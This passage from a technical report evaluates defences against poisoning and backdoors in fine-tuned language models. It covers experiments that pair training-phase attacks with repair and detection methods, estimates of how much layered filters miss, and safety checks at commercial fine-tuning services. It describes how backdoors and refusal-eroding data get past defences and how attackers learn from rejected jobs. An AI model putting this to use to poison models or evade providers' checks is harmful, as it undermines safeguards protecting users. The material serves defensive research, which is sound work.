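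The refusal test and the auditing agent only detect damage, so even where they have a good grade, the provider still has to repair or block the damaged model. Some grades also depend on very few experiments. For example, the "good" grade for filters against harmless-looking poison comes from GradShield alone.

Poisoned examples that look harmless are a practical threat even to small models. Li and colleagues found that training on harmless data chosen to reduce refusals cut the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 74% to 6%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 100% to 22%.

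Li and colleagues also tested SaLoRA, which keeps adapter updates away from directions that matter for safety, on both clean and poisoned data. After training on 5,000 Alpaca examples with SaLoRA, both models refused 99% of harmful requests. When 250 of the 5,000 examples were openly harmful, the attack success rate (ASR) was 84% on Llama and 88% on Qwen, compared with 96% and 94% for ordinary LoRA. They conclude that SaLoRA works better against benign drift than against attacks. But SaLoRA had almost no benign drift to prevent, because training on the clean data with ordinary LoRA raised Llama's refusal rate from 82% to 95% and lowered Qwen's only from 100% to 99%.

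### Attacks and defences from different phases

The same study, from May 2026, is the broadest test of defences against attacks from a different phase of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues used five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Three were base models, which have had no instruction or safety training, and two were instruct models, which have had such training. They made five pairings, each of an attack from before, during or after fine-tuning and a defence from another phase.

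In two of the pairings, the attacker planted a backdoor during fine-tuning and the defender tried to repair the model afterwards. One repair method, Antidote, scores weights by how much they contribute to harmful answers and deletes the highest-scoring ones in a single pass. The other, SafeLoRA, compares the base and instruct versions of a model to estimate the direction in which safety training moved the weights. It then takes the adapter layers that deviate most from that direction and projects them back onto it.

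| ASR on triggered requests, before → after repair | Antidote | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

Antidote clearly helped one model and made another much worse. On the 3-billion-parameter base model, it also raised the ASR on requests *without* the trigger from 4% to 88%. SafeLoRA did less harm but usually left most of the backdoor in place. Each figure comes from 50 requests, so SafeLoRA's improvement on each of the two larger Llama models amounts to five or six answers.

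The backdoor itself was also unreliable. On the Qwen instruct model it reached 4% and 8% in these two experiments, but 56% in another in the same study. A provider that saw only the first two results might think this model resists the attack.

The other three pairings went worse for the defender:

- SafeLoRA against a malicious adapter that the attacker merged with a useful one. The ASR started between 90% and 96% and fell by about four points at most.
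- BEAT, which looks for triggered requests while the model is running, against the same backdoor as in the table. It caught at most 2% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, where flagging requests at random would catch about 5%.
- Three defences from before fine-tuning, including Vaccine and RepNoise, against a backdoor in the embedding layer (where the model turns tokens into vectors). The ASR was 100% in 24 of 27 measurements and 98% in the other three.

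BEAT compares how the model answers a harmful test question with and without the incoming request attached. The method relies on triggered requests changing the answer more than clean ones do. It failed on two of the base models because triggered requests nearly always caused the smaller change. Reversing the scores would have separated triggered requests from clean ones quite well, but a provider would need some triggered requests to find that out.

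Li and colleagues conclude that defences built for one phase rarely work against attacks from another. Their results fit that, but the difference in phase may not be the cause. The embedding backdoor made models mislabel a film review, whereas Vaccine and RepNoise are meant to preserve refusals, so they would probably have failed against it in any phase. SaLoRA acts during training, when the poison also arrives, but it still left an attack success rate of at least 84%. It may matter more whether a defence acts on the part of the model that the attack changes, and whether it protects the behaviour under attack.

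None of the five pairings combines two defences, so they can't show whether the effects of layered defences add up. Li and colleagues recommend combining phases and cite Vaccine and Lisa as complementary, but the experiment they refer to tests Lisa without Vaccine. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, warn that the effects of attacks don't simply add up either, since a backdoor can make a model harder for someone else to copy. Antidote's results suggest that a badly matched repair step could undo the protection from earlier layers.

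### How much three layers would miss

Suppose that a provider filters the file, constrains the training and audits the finished model. The filter misses 20% of attacks, the constraint fails against 50%, and the audit misses 44%, like Egler's auditing agent at a 1% false-alarm rate. (The first two figures are invented.) If the three fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is

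$$0.20 \times 0.50 \times 0.44 = 0.044$$

or 4.4%. But independence is an assumption. If every attack that passes the filter also passes the other two layers, 20% get through, and the second and third layers contribute nothing. The total can't be higher than that for a fixed set of attacks, because the filter stops the other 80%. It could also be zero, if the later layers happened to stop exactly what the filter missed.

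Real layers probably fail together to some extent, because some attacks are simply better than others. Suppose that 80% of the attacks are crude and 20% are careful, and that within each group the layers do fail independently:

| | Crude attacks | Careful attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Constraint fails | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Audit misses | 35% | 80% | 44% |
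| All three fail | 0.7% | 57.6% | 12.1% |

Each layer's overall miss rate is the same as before, but the combined miss rate is nearly three times as high. Testing the layers one at a time would not show this increase, so the provider has to run the same attacks through all the layers and count how many get past all of them.

MetaDefense provides a little empirical evidence. Its check on unfinished answers stopped many disguised attacks by itself but added little to the check on requests, so the two checks must have missed many of the same attacks.

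An adaptive attacker makes the overlap worse. Someone who knows about all three layers will discard any attack that one of them stops, so the remaining attacks pass all three. This pushes the share of attacks that succeed from 4.4% towards 20%. It can exceed 20%, because that limit assumes the mix of attacks stays the same. If every attacker in the example switched to careful attacks, the filter's miss rate would rise to 80%, and 57.6% of attacks would succeed.

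The layers also share weaknesses that an attacker could use. Many defences take their examples of harm from BeaverTails or similar datasets, so a kind of harm missing from those datasets might get past a filter, a training constraint and a refusal test alike. A provider would gain more from a layer that uses different evidence than from a second filter trained on similar data.

Adding layers also makes the service worse for honest customers. If the filter and the audit each wrongly reject 1% of clean jobs, together they reject up to 2%, and the training constraint may lower accuracy for customers whose jobs are accepted.

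### Measures outside the model

Some evidence about an attack is in neither the file nor the weights. The most useful is probably a record of where each example came from. Imagine a file of 10,000 examples in which a filter flags 30, and 27 of those come from a contributor who supplied 300 examples in total. If the flags had fallen at random, that contributor would have had about one. The customer can then set aside all 300, including any poison that the filter missed. (The contributor may be an innocent specialist in poisons, so it is worth asking first.)

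Such records help an honest customer much more than they help a provider facing a malicious customer, who can falsify them. They also work less well if one attacker contributes under many names.

Adapters need similar records, because companies download them from strangers. In Li's experiments, merging a malicious adapter with a useful one cut a Qwen model's refusal rate from about 98% to 10% or less, while its accuracy on the useful task fell by at most about a point. Li and colleagues propose that publishers sign adapters cryptographically and that sharing sites test adapters before listing them. A signature would prove who published the adapter and that nobody has altered it since. A dishonest publisher could still sign a malicious adapter, but users would know whom to hold responsible.

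Identity checks matter mostly because attackers can try again. Even with a combined miss rate of 4.4%, an attacker who submits 50 jobs has a good chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent:

$$1 - (1 - 0.044)^{50} \approx 0.89$$

Opening a new account after each rejection has to be difficult, or the layers only delay the attacker. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails its safety checks, and it tells the customer which categories of harm caused the failure. This is fair to an honest customer, but it also lets an attacker learn from failed attempts without paying for them. OpenAI warns in *Safety checks* that a whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations, and asks its customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

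Limits on access can also protect a customer from its own staff and contributors. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, ordinary users can train a model, but only owners can deploy it. An ordinary user who trains a model on a poisoned file therefore can't deploy it alone, though this protects the customer only if the owner tests the model before approving it.

Providers can loosen controls for customers they have vetted. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) describes looser moderation for approved business uses, with protections for children and privacy that no customer can change. But approval at one stage may not carry over to another. Ayala's *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (2025) reports that an organisation with permission to change Microsoft's content filters still could not train a classifier, because the training-stage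 check rejected examples of violence that the classifier needed.

Finally, a provider that hosts a model can withdraw it. This is the only measure here that still works after all the others have failed, but someone has to notice the harm first. If the attacker rarely uses the backdoor, the model could stay in service for a long time.

### What fine-tuning services offered in late 2026

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the best known, had nearly closed by December 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company shut out new organisations in May, then in July also shut out existing ones that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI gives no safety reason for the closure. Under its timetable, the company also removed tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on October 23, so outside researchers can no longer repeat many of the best-known experiments on a commercial service.

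OpenAI apparently screens training files as well as testing the finished models. In a post on its forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports getting an error message about an "unsafe training file", although OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. If the customer ran that tool correctly, the internal screen is stricter or uses different criteria.

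Microsoft offers more, but its list of OpenAI models is shrinking. In the spring, its guide listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview, plus four open-weight models, including Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Early in the year, Microsoft promised to keep GPT-4o tuning open to existing customers until at least the end of September. It also planned to end GPT-4.1 tuning when it retired the base model, and in June it listed the retirement date as October 14. If it kept to those dates, a new customer in December would find mostly open-weight models.

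Both of Microsoft's automatic checks use four categories of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. This list comes from documentation old enough to call GPT-4o one of the most advanced tunable models, so Microsoft may have extended it since. None of the four obviously covers malware or fraud, whereas OpenAI's 13 categories include advice on illicit acts. Microsoft also accepts training files of up to 512 megabytes, which is roughly half a million examples at about a kilobyte each, and 0.1% of them would be 500.

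Google Cloud still offers supervised fine-tuning for some Gemini models, but it was slow to add support for the newest ones. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer facing the planned shutdown of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026 complained that no Gemini 3 model could yet be tuned. Customers can also tune open models such as Llama 3.1, using either an adapter or full training, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

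AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) lists three ways of customising Amazon's Nova models: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement fine-tuning and distillation from a larger model. For customised models that run on SageMaker, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automatic classifiers that look for harmful content while the model is in use. No human reviews the requests or answers, which protects customers' privacy but means that nobody can read the conversation to check whether an alarm was right.

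A newer kind of service gives the customer much more control. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Thinking Machines' Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025. Customers write their own training script for an open-weight model, and Tinker runs it across many processors. According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, they can also download the trained checkpoints. The provider could still screen the data and test a checkpoint before releasing it. But constraining the training is harder when the customer writes the training loop, and once the customer has downloaded the weights, the provider can no longer check requests or withdraw the model.
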